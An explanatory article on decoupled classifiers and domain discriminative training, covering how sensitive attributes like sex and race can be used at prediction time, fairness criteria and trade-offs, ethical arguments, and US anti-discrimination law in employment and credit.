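# Decoupled Classifiers and Domain Discriminative Training: Using Sensitive Attributes at Prediction Time

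## What it means to use a sensitive attribute at prediction time

Decoupled classifiers and domain discriminative training are two machine-learning methods that use a person's group when making a prediction about them. The characteristic that defines the group, such as sex, race or age, is called the *sensitive attribute*. Decoupled classification trains a separate model for each group and applies each group's model to its members. Domain discriminative training trains a single network to predict the group and the outcome together, then corrects for the link between the two in the training data.

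"Using" an attribute can mean several different things, and each asks for different data. An example from medicine helps to keep them apart.

### A diagnostic model for two groups

A classifier is a rule that uses the known facts of a case, called its features, to predict an unknown one. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays, with sex as the sensitive attribute, an example from *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020). During training, the developers collect old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit those diagnoses as closely as possible. At prediction time, the model takes a new patient's X-ray and returns a score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability of pneumonia. A doctor takes a second look at anyone whose score is above a threshold.

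The hospital then tries the model on 2,000 patients. The figures are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have pneumonia | 200 | 100 |
| Have pneumonia, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Have pneumonia, missed (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 80 | 90 |

The error rate is the share of all patients whom the model gets wrong, which is 12% for men and 11% for women. It combines two mistakes with very different consequences, so it helps to measure each separately. A missed pneumonia may go untreated, while a false alarm takes up some of a doctor's time. The false negative rate is the share of sick patients whom the model misses, and it is 20% for both sexes. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags as sick, and it is 10% for both.

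One more number matters a good deal later on. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the condition. Write A for the group and Y for the truth, with Y = 1 meaning pneumonia, and the base rate of group a is

P(Y = 1 | A = a).

Here it is 20% for men and 10% for women. Gaps of this size occur in real data. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that in MIMIC-CXR, a large public X-ray collection, 27% of scans from White patients were labeled with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 16% of scans from Black patients.

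### Four designs

The hospital's records state each patient's sex. The developers can do four things with that entry.

Developers of a model that reads X-rays can ignore the patient's sex and train one model on everybody's X-rays, called a *pooled classifier*. Or they can use sex only in training, for instance by penalising the model whenever it flags men and women at different rates, and then deploy a model that takes only the X-ray as input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call methods of this second kind disparate learning processes. Both approaches produce a *group-blind classifier*, which does not receive the attribute when it predicts.

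They can also feed sex to the model as an input alongside the X-ray, or use it to choose which model or threshold to apply to the patient. Both approaches produce a *group-aware classifier*, one whose prediction depends explicitly on the attribute.

In simple models, adding a sensitive attribute as an input allows much less variation between groups than using it to select a separate model. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, has the form logistic(w·x + v·s) if sex, s, is an extra input. Sex then moves the weighted sum up or down by a fixed amount, and the weights w on the X-ray features stay the same for everyone. With one model per sex, the form is logistic(wₛ·x), and every weight can differ. *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case in which one feature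 predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups, but in opposite directions. No single linear classifier can do better than chance on both groups at once, even with the group as an input, while two separate linear classifiers get everyone right. The difference is smaller for more flexible models. For example, a decision tree of unlimited size can branch on sex at the first step and so contain a separate tree for each sex.

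Selecting a threshold for each group takes the least work of the group-aware options. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, start from an already trained score and do not change it. They need outcomes and groups for a sample of people to choose the thresholds, and after that only each new person's score and group. A hospital that bought its model from a vendor could do this without retraining anything.

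| Design | Needed for training | Needed at prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute never used | Features, outcomes | Features |
| Attribute used only in training | Features, outcomes, group | Features |
| Attribute as one more input | Features, outcomes, group | Features, group |
| Attribute selects the model | Features, outcomes, group | Features, group |
| Attribute selects the threshold | Existing score, outcomes, group | Score, group |

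A hospital that has no record of sex can train the pooled classifier in the first row, but it cannot fill in the two columns of the earlier table, so it cannot find out whether the model works worse for women.

### Three criteria and the base rate

The hospital can use the same statistical criteria to judge whichever design it picks. These criteria depend only on the attribute, the true outcome and the model's output, so an auditor can check them without inspecting the model's internals. Ŷ denotes the decision (1 means flagged), and R denotes the score it is based on.

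*Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

The model in the example fails the criterion because it flags 24% of men and 17% of women. A perfect model would also fail, since it would flag only the 20% of men and 10% of women who are ill. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and also point out that a decision-maker can meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match.

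*Equalized odds* requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The example passes. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which asks only for equal true positive rates.

*Calibration* within groups requires a score to mean what it appears to mean in each group, so that of the women who score 0.3, 30% have pneumonia, and likewise of the men:

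P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r.

Even a yes-or-no flag, which is cruder than a score, shows the problem. Of the 240 flagged men, 160 (67%) are ill, compared with 80 of the 170 flagged women (47%). A doctor told that a flag means a 59% chance of pneumonia, which is true of the two sexes together, would underestimate the risk for flagged men and overestimate it for flagged women.

The cause is the base rate. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, but there are more healthy women for each sick one, so false alarms make up a larger share of the women's flags. Better engineering can shrink this effect but not eliminate it. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that scores can meet three criteria at once only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: the scores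 are calibrated within each group, sick people have the same average score in both groups, and healthy people have the same average score in both groups. The theorem holds for any way of computing the scores, including all four designs, so a hospital whose groups have different base rates has to decide which criterion it cares about.

Calibration is often the easy criterion to meet. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that training without a fairness constraint tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated for each group, but only if the model can detect the group from the attribute itself or from other features.

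### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Models can usually meet that condition, because other features carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these *redundant encodings*. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a loan application that omits gender but lists "nurse" in the applicant's job history. A lender can guess the applicant's gender from the job history, but cannot easily remove it because it is needed to judge the loan.

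*Classification* describes a case in which no single feature is that informative, but many features each differ very slightly between two groups. Suppose that within each group the features are independent and follow bell curves, and that the two groups' averages on each feature are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If the groups are the same size, the best guess of a person's group from one feature is right 54% of the time. With 100 features it is right 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. An X-ray has many more than 400 pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

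Lipton and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which some function g recovers the attribute from the features, so that z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses the attribute then makes the same decisions as f(x, g(x)), which is formally group-blind because it uses only the features.

Medical images come close to this limit for some attributes. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which clinical experts often cannot do. On chest X-rays, the networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither body-mass index nor diagnoses could explain this result on their own, since predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55,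 and from diagnoses alone no more than 0.61.

How well a model can infer a sensitive attribute from an image varies a lot with the attribute and the kind of image. In *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The average AUC over all organs was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for self-reported race. For sex, the AUC ranged from 0.970 in stomach tissue to 0.594 in the pancreas. Leaving sex out of the inputs therefore hides very little from a model for stomach slides, but it may come closer to hiding the patient's sex from a model for pancreas slides.

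This evidence shows that the information is available to a model, but not that a given diagnostic model uses it, as Chen and colleagues note. Glocker and colleagues explain how a network can encode race without using it for diagnosis. The last layer of a network weights the features that earlier layers have computed. One set of weights may give the diagnosis, while a very different set would give the patient's race. In that case, race can be predicted from the network's features but plays no part in the diagnosis.

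One way to test whether a model uses a sensitive attribute is to remove the information about it and see what changes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) did this with the numerical summaries that three image networks produce from chest X-rays. It erased whatever a linear model could read from those summaries about sex, race and age, then trained diagnostic models on what was left. Age groups then differed less in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a model calls sick patients healthy, so the erased information had been affecting diagnoses, at least for age. The experiment cannot show that the models had relied on age itself, because erasing age also removes any signs of disease that are correlated with it.

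### The two methods

Decoupled classification belongs to the last of the four designs, in which the attribute selects the model. In the version of Dwork and colleagues, the developers split the training data by group and run an ordinary learning algorithm on each part, which yields several candidate models per group. They then choose one model for each group so that the combination does best on a *joint loss*, a single objective that can weigh accuracy against differences between the groups. At prediction the system looks up the patient's group, g(x), and applies that group's model:

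γ(x) = c_g(x)(x),

where c₁ is the model for group 1, c₂ the model for group 2, and so on. In the hospital, a man's X-ray goes to the men's model and a woman's to the women's.

Domain discriminative training comes from computer vision, where researchers call the group or condition that an image belongs to its *domain*. Wang, Qinami and colleagues train one network to predict every combination of class and domain. For the hospital that makes four outputs: man with pneumonia, woman with pneumonia, healthy man, healthy woman. If most pneumonia cases in the training data were men, the network will lean towards "pneumonia" whenever an X-ray looks male. To undo this, the developers divide each predicted probability by how common that combination was in training, a step known as *prior shift correction*, and then add up over the domains:

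ŷ = the class y with the largest value of Σ_d P(y, d | x) / P(y, d).

The system adds the corrected figure for "man with pneumonia" to the one for "woman with pneumonia", does the same for the two healthy outputs, and returns the label with the larger total. This treats all four combinations as equally common, a strong assumption in a hospital where most patients are healthy.

### Supplied and inferred groups

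Both methods need group labels in training, but only decoupled classifiers need them again at prediction, because the system uses the label g(x) to select which model to run. Domain discriminative training needs only the image at prediction, since the network's own outputs include an estimate of the group. Its data requirements therefore place it in the second row of the table of designs, with the methods that use the attribute only in training. It still counts as group-aware, because the group appears explicitly in the calculation of each prediction.

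Mathematically, a supplied group is a special case of an inferred one. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) explains this using the probability that a person belongs to a group, which can be anything from 0 to 1 when the classifier has only the features, but is exactly 0 or 1 once someone supplies the group. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025), the most accurate classifier under an approximate fairness constraint adjusts each person's decision threshold by a weighted sum of these probabilities, whether the group is supplied or inferred. For example, a patient who is recorded as female gets the full correction for women, while a patient whose X-ray looks 70% likely to be a woman's gets a blend of the corrections for women and men.

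The two methods therefore fail differently at the hospital. Decoupled classifiers stop if a patient's record has no entry for sex and apply the wrong model if the entry is wrong, but the fault is at least visible in the record. Domain discriminative training returns an answer for every X-ray, even one that gives poor evidence of sex, so the poor evidence can go unnoticed. Dwork and colleagues call it an oversimplification to treat group membership as an input bit, since the information may be obscured and the groups ambiguous. Inferring the group does not remove the ambiguity, because the network learned the groups from the same labels.

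## Arguments for and against treating groups with different models

An institution that knows a person's group still has to decide whether to use it in its predictions. The main argument for group-aware classifiers is that they can make fewer mistakes, especially about groups for which a pooled classifier predicts poorly. Critics answer that people can have a fair complaint about how an institution judged them even if the judgment was accurate.

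### When a feature means different things

A pooled classifier that cannot detect group membership treats each feature the same way for everyone. Suppose a social network treats a unique name as a sign of a fake profile. That works for users with European names, because European parents mostly choose from a small stock of first names. Many Native American parents value a name that nobody else has, so the same rule flags real people. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) repeats this example from Joshua Kroll and colleagues and adds two about predicting which defendants will reoffend. In the first, which is hypothetical, unstable housing predicts reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. The second, drug arrests, has a clearer mechanism. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, two people who sold the same amount of drugs can have very different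 arrest records, so a model that gives every arrest the same weight will overstate the risk of the more heavily policed person.

A small difference in group size can determine which group's pattern a pooled classifier learns. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) constructed a data set with two yes-or-no features and two groups, where the features relate to the outcome in one group in the opposite way from the other. Three of the four feature combinations have the same counts, so the table lists those counts once.

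| | "No" on both features | Each of the other three combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 positive, 101 negative | 101 positive, 50 negative |
| Group B | 100 positive, 50 negative | 50 positive, 100 negative |
| Together | 150 positive, 151 negative | 151 positive, 150 negative |

With a separate model for each group, the error rate is 33% in both. A pooled classifier is based on the bottom row, where group A's pattern leads by one person in every combination. It therefore adopts A's model and misclassifies 400 of the 600 people in group B, or 67%. This is worse for group B than a coin toss, and it happens because group A has four more members. A developer who noticed the gap and required equal accuracy would get a 50% error rate in both groups, which is better for B but still much worse than the 33% from separate models. Real groups are rarely exact opposites, so the example shows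 how large the loss can be rather than its typical size.

Ustun and colleagues connect this to two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (do the best you can) and non-maleficence (do no harm). A hospital that follows both should want the most accurate model for each group, as long as no group ends up worse off. A small group could end up worse off because it may not have enough cases to train a good model of its own.

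An economic version of the argument applies even to people who care about more than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that an institution that values fairness should change how it uses a prediction, for instance by setting different thresholds for different groups, but not the prediction itself. A college that wants to admit more Black students still has to choose which ones, and it will choose better with the best available estimate of how each would do. In their college admissions example, including variables such as race in the prediction could increase both equity and efficiency.

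Another argument is based on fairness to individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires a classifier to treat similar people similarly. The closer two people are on a distance measure designed for the task, the closer their chances of each decision must be. The measure may need to take group membership into account, which is the "awareness" in the title. In the social network example, a unique Native American name and a common European name are similar evidence of a real person, but a measure that ignores culture would put them far apart.

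The measure is hard to obtain. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) calls it a challenging assumption that anyone knows the distance between every pair of people, and suggests asking a panel of experts about a small sample of pairs. A sample cannot ensure fairness for all the other pairs, so the guarantee is weaker. The experts would also have to decide whether two people with the same record but from different groups count as alike, which is the question people disagree about.

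### One standard for everyone

One objection to separate models is that similar people deserve similar treatment, a principle that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links to Aristotle's "justice as consistency". In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) describe two defendants awaiting sentence for burglary, one Black and one white, with matching records that include two earlier convictions for drug possession. The court's risk model has a separate "track", or set of weights, for each race. Because police arrest Black Americans disproportionately for drug offences, the model adds one point per drug conviction for Black defendants and two for white defendants. Other factors give each defendant six points, so the white defendant scores ten, which counts as high risk, and the Black defendant scores eight, which does not.

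Hellman replies that both tracks follow the same standard of using only the factors that are relevant for the person in question. If the lower weight correctly allows for uneven policing, the two defendants have equal records but unequal risks, so they are not like cases. This is a good reply, but it depends entirely on the weights being correct. A developer who guessed at them, or estimated them from a few dozen cases, would need to give the white defendant a better justification.

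Different thresholds are harder to defend in this way, because they treat people with the same risk score differently. The usual example is COMPAS, a tool that many US states use to score defendants from 1 to 10 for bail, sentencing and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as medium or high risk about twice as often as white defendants, though the tool's developers disputed the analysis. A court could narrow such a gap by classing white defendants as high risk at scores of 6 or above, and Black defendants only at 8 or above.

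Purves and Davis argue that the moral difference between separate thresholds and separate tracks lies in what people could know before the court looks at their case. With separate thresholds, every white defendant who will not reoffend has reason to prefer the threshold for Black defendants, because it lowers the chance of a false alarm whatever else is in the file. With separate tracks, the preference depends on the file. A white defendant with unstable housing might prefer the track for Black defendants, while one with little schooling might not. Separate tracks can also reduce false alarms in both groups at once, which benefits the average member of each group who will not reoffend.

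They do not conclude that different thresholds are wrong. Raising the threshold for Black defendants does not change how white defendants are classified, because the number of low-risk labels is not fixed. Jobs and university places are limited, so an offer to one applicant means a rejection for another. However, this comparison considers only the effects on defendants. A higher threshold also labels more people who go on to reoffend as low-risk, and their crimes harm other people.

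The legal scholar Aziz Huq would count effects on Black people whom the tool never scored. Hellman argues that those effects can't settle whether the tool is fair to the people it did score. She imagines an exam that gives many well-prepared men low grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam might benefit from less competition, but it would still be unfair to the men who took it.

### The claim to be treated as an individual

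A defendant might accept different standards in principle and still object to being judged by what other people of the same race have done. But every statistical classifier bases its predictions about a person on what other people have done. A pooled classifier, for example, bases its prediction for someone with unstable housing on the records of other people with unstable housing. Removing race makes the comparison group larger and less similar to the person, so it does not seem to treat the person more as an individual.

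In a more ambitious reply, Hellman compares separate tracks to police acting on a witness's description. If a witness describes an attacker as a Black man and the police look for a Black man, they use race but rely on a generalisation about witnesses, not about Black people. She thinks separate tracks similarly rely on a generalisation about how well housing predicts reoffending, given a person's race. Purves and Davis show why the comparison fails. To get from that generalisation to a score for a particular white defendant, the court also needs the premise that a white person with unstable housing reoffends with a certain probability. This is a generalisation about white people, although a narrow one. The police need no such premise about Black people to act on the witness's description.

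Purves and Davis have the better argument here, but it weakens the case for separate models less than it might seem. An objection to generalising from other people applies to every risk score, including group-blind ones, while an objection to generalising by race in particular requires a reason why race differs from housing.

### Stigma and hidden causes

One such reason is the history of the category. A separate model for Black patients or defendants can encourage the belief that races differ by nature, and people who believe this may treat the group worse in ways unrelated to the model. Developers reinforce the belief when they treat race as a fixed attribute, like blood type. Racial classification is much less stable. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) cites research in which unemployment, incarceration and poverty affect how people classify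 themselves and others. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, fairness researchers justify their choice of racial categories partly by which data are available and what earlier papers did, so a choice can come to seem natural through repetition.

Defenders can reply that an institution needs the categories anyway to find out whether its model works worse for some groups. But this only justifies recording race, since a hospital can use race to check a model without using it to make predictions. To answer the objection fully, defenders have to show that the group gains enough accuracy to outweigh the stigma, and that gain varies from case to case. The objection is also much weaker for some attributes than for others; few people, for example, would find a separate X-ray model for women demeaning.

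A related worry is that a group label does not show why groups differ. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in US higher education. Asian students are over-represented relative to white students despite a history of anti-Asian discrimination, whereas the gap between Black and white students results from discrimination. Both gaps violate demographic parity, and giving a model access to race does not enable it to distinguish them. Similarly, a risk model can be trained to give less weight to drug arrests for Black defendants without anyone asking why the police make so many of those arrests. Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, distinguishes work that begins with an algorithmic question from work that begins with a setting where racism has left a legacy. Developers who begin with the setting are more likely to ask about the policing.

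But a group-blind classifier hides the same causes while appearing neutral, so the worry about hidden causes is not a reason to prefer it. Fazelpour and Lipton draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's point that although a just society might ignore race, an unjust society does not necessarily become just by ignoring it. Okafor's *The Myth of Colorblind Fairness*, written two years after the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023, reports economic research suggesting that colour-blind policies can themselves create inequality.

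There is reason to look beyond the classifier, whichever design an institution picks. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, whom Hellman discusses, proposes changing what a high-risk score leads to. If a high score led to support instead of jail, a higher rate of false alarms among Black defendants would matter less. An institution whose classifier has been declared fair may feel little pressure to consider such changes. Fazelpour and Lipton mention the hiring company Pymetrics, which described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" based on a single parity measure.

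### Using the attribute only in training

Disparate learning processes seem to avoid most of these objections because the final decision doesn't use anyone's group membership. Researchers have often assumed that the law requires this, but *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that not every use of race counts as disparate treatment.

Lipton and colleagues examined how this compromise affects individuals. They simulated 2,000 job applicants to an employer who had always hired on experience alone. Applicants with more than about ten years of experience had a better than even chance of an offer. The women averaged five years of experience and the men eleven. The women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then used a disparate learning process developed by Zafar and colleagues to equalise the hiring rates of men and women.

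It succeeded in hiring women at 105% of the men's rate by favoring applicants with long hair. Several women with more than twelve years of experience lost offers they would have received under the old rule, because their hair was short. Several long-haired men with too little experience gained offers.

Hair length was chosen as an example because it is obviously irrelevant to the job, but the mechanism is general. A classifier that does not use sex as an input can raise women's hiring rate only by favouring people who resemble women in the data. Any feature that correlates with sex then becomes useful, even if it is irrelevant to the job, so developers have an incentive to add more such features.

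Fazelpour and Lipton point out that in university admissions, a blind method that favours applicants who resemble women will favour those in subfields that women already choose, such as human-computer interaction, and penalise those in male-dominated subfields, such as machine learning. It will therefore penalise women in the fields that most lack women.

Hellman's *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* defends selecting by proxy. It treats differential treatment by race and the intent to harm as separate wrongs in US constitutional law, and argues that a neutral rule adopted to increase diversity need not involve either. This may answer a rejected man who objects to the institution's motives, but it does not address the objection of the experienced woman with short hair that the employer rejected her for an irrelevant reason.

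### Why group-specific thresholds are optimal

Lipton and colleagues also proved that no group-blind rule can beat group-specific thresholds at combining accuracy with equal acceptance rates. Write p(x, a) for the probability of a positive outcome, given a person's features x and group a, and let d be 1 if the rule accepts the person and 0 if it rejects them. The rule's accuracy is

E[d · (2p(x, a) − 1)] + a constant.

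Accepting someone with p = 0.8 rather than rejecting them therefore adds 0.6 to the expected number of correct decisions, while accepting someone with p = 0.4 subtracts 0.2.

Now fix the share of each group that the rule must accept. Suppose it accepts someone with p = 0.55 and rejects a member of the same group with p = 0.60. Swapping the two leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and adds 0.10 to the expected number of correct decisions. The best rule leaves no such swap to make, so within each group it accepts the people with the highest probabilities. In other words, it accepts anyone for whom

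p(x, a) ≥ tₐ,

where the threshold tₐ depends only on the group. A group-blind rule with the same two acceptance rates is less accurate unless it makes the same decisions. The thresholds can also protect individuals: an institution can require that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an acceptance that they had before, and the best rule still consists of one threshold per group.

This optimal rule uses the group twice, once to estimate the probability and once to choose the threshold. These uses correspond to the separate tracks and separate thresholds of Purves and Davis. A person who accepts using the group only to estimate the probability can therefore have the better predictions, but will not in general reach equal acceptance rates.

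Lipton and colleagues tested the theory on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they introduced a bias by changing 25% of the women's acceptances to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Compared with an unconstrained classifier, the disparate learning process changed 43 applicants from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, all of whom had records that looked more like a man's.

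Without any constraint, women's acceptance rate was 71.4% of men's. The blind method raised this ratio to 77.6%, and thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy. The blind method could not raise it further, but thresholds brought it to almost 100% while losing less than one additional percentage point of accuracy.

The differences were larger on public data sets. The table shows the same ratio for three methods, with thresholds set so that accuracy matches the blind method's.

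| Prediction | Groups | No constraint | Blind method | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Gender | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | Gender | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

On the income data, accuracy was 0.85 throughout, but the blind method left women slightly further behind than using no constraint did. On the credit data, it reduced the ratio and lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. Lipton and colleagues attribute that failure to approximations in this method, so a better blind method might have done better. On the marketing data, a blind method reached parity on its own, but the theorem implies that no blind method can beat the best thresholds.

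### Other fairness criteria

The proof covers equal or nearly equal acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to criteria such as equal opportunity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) show in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, the Bayes-optimal classifier again consists of a threshold for each group. A Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one possible when the true probabilities are known.

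For demographic parity between two groups, the thresholds are

1/2 ± t / (2 × the group's share of the population),

with a plus for the group that would otherwise have the higher acceptance rate and a minus for the other. The number t is as small as the permitted gap allows. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the population and t is 0.08, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.30. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because each extra acceptance changes that group's rate four times as much. This sharpens the complaint about a double standard: the rule accepts a member of the smaller group with a 31% chance of success and rejects a member of the larger group with a 54% chance.

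Zeng and colleagues also prove that the loss of accuracy grows at least as fast as the gap shrinks. Closing the last few percentage points of the gap therefore loses the most accuracy, and an institution that can tolerate a small gap may avoid much of the loss. The starting threshold of 1/2 changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. For a hospital that considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm, it falls to 0.1.

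Their formula for the case where the attribute is unavailable at prediction explains the hair-length example, because it blends the two groups' thresholds. Suppose there are equally many men and women, with thresholds of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women when the rule can use gender. With the same t, a blind rule would apply a threshold of 0.56 to a woman whose features make her look 80% likely to be a man. The unfairness to her remains even in the best possible blind rule, so it is not a defect of one algorithm.

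### What the theorems leave open

These proofs require the true probabilities, but developers only have estimates. The estimates are usually worst for small groups, whose thresholds also move the furthest. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can make the theoretical gains hard to achieve.

The labels matter just as much, because accuracy is measured against them. The bias in the admissions experiment was unusually easy to correct. Changing a random quarter of women's acceptances into rejections multiplies every woman's probability of acceptance by 0.75. The ranking among women stays correct, and a model that estimates women's probabilities separately can undo the damage by lowering their threshold from 0.5 to 0.375. If a committee had instead rejected mainly women with children, the ranking among women would be wrong, and a lower threshold would mostly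 admit women without children.

Finally, proving that a method is the most efficient way to reach parity does not show that parity is worth reaching. Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, for example from biased data, but not as unfair in itself. Fazelpour and Lipton think that parity measures are useful for finding problems but of little use for deciding what to do about them. They give the example of a judge who treats all groups equally by denying every defendant parole without considering the facts, which leaves every defendant with a grievance.

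The right aim also depends on the institution. Ustun and colleagues consider parity appropriate for hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment may be wrongful discrimination, but not for medicine. If a hospital's patient groups have different base rates, it has little use for thresholds that flag an equal share of each group. It could still benefit from the other part of the optimal rule, the more accurate estimate of each patient's risk.

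## What the law permits

A hospital may usually give a diagnostic model the patient's sex, but an employer that gave a hiring model the applicant's sex would almost certainly break the law in the United States and the European Union. The rules depend on the kind of decision and on the attribute, and several of them changed in 2025 and 2026.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. A group-aware classifier mainly risks disparate treatment, while a group-blind classifier mainly risks disparate impact. Lipton and colleagues call a decision rule's use of group membership *treatment disparity*. Whether it legally counts as disparate treatment depends on the statute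 and its exceptions.

### Employment

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and an accurate prediction is no defence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city agency required women to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the agency, because the statute protects individuals and many women die earlier than the average man. An employer with separate hiring models for men and women would be relying on the same kind of generalisation.

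Lipton and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal, but Title VII has explicitly prohibited employers from using them on employment tests since 1991. The ban also covers any other adjustment of test results by group. A model that scores job applicants very probably counts as an employment test. The statute has an exception for jobs that require a particular sex, religion or national origin, but it is narrow and does not cover race.

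Employers can't simply ignore group differences either. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to the job. Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Once a worker shows that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

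These two duties conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams and discarded the results when white candidates did much better than Black candidates, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that discarding the results was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a gap in results alone is not enough.

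Federal agencies have since largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, directs them to avoid using it as far as possible, and the agency that enforces Title VII told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. However, a president cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves.

### Credit

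The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which amended that regulation, the CFPB explains that directly considering one of these characteristics when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment. That rules out separate credit models for men and women, however accurate they are.

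Age is the exception, because the Act lets a lender use it in a credit-scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", provided that the system does not count old age, which Regulation B defines as 62 or older, against an applicant. The lender must derive the system from data on both creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically.

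The official commentary on Regulation B covers a form of decoupled classification called age-split scorecards. A lender may use one scorecard for people in their twenties and another for everyone older. This system does not count as scoring age, because the second scorecard covers a wide range of ages. If the lender adds a scorecard for a narrow range that includes people over 62, it must make sure that the system does not penalise them as a class.

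The law restricts the use of age more when a person makes the judgment. CFPB commentary allows a lender to combine a score that uses age with a loan officer's assessment, but the officer may consider age only when it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness. For example, the officer may use age to estimate the repayment date of a reverse mortgage, which lets older homeowners borrow against their homes.

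The 2026 rule reversed a policy on disparate impact in credit that dated from 1977. Regulation B had allowed claims based on a lending practice's effects, but the CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not. Its main argument is that Title VII and the Fair Housing Act contain phrases that refer to the effects of an action, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the credit statute contains none. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the agency is departing from 50 years of consistent congressional, judicial and regulatory authority. The CFPB acknowledges that two federal appeals courts had accepted such claims and that two more had assumed they were possible, but considers those decisions thinly reasoned. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

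The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site, fair-housing groups and two companies have sued to overturn it, but they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The court has scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027. Whatever the outcome, mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and other lenders can still face them in states with their own rules.

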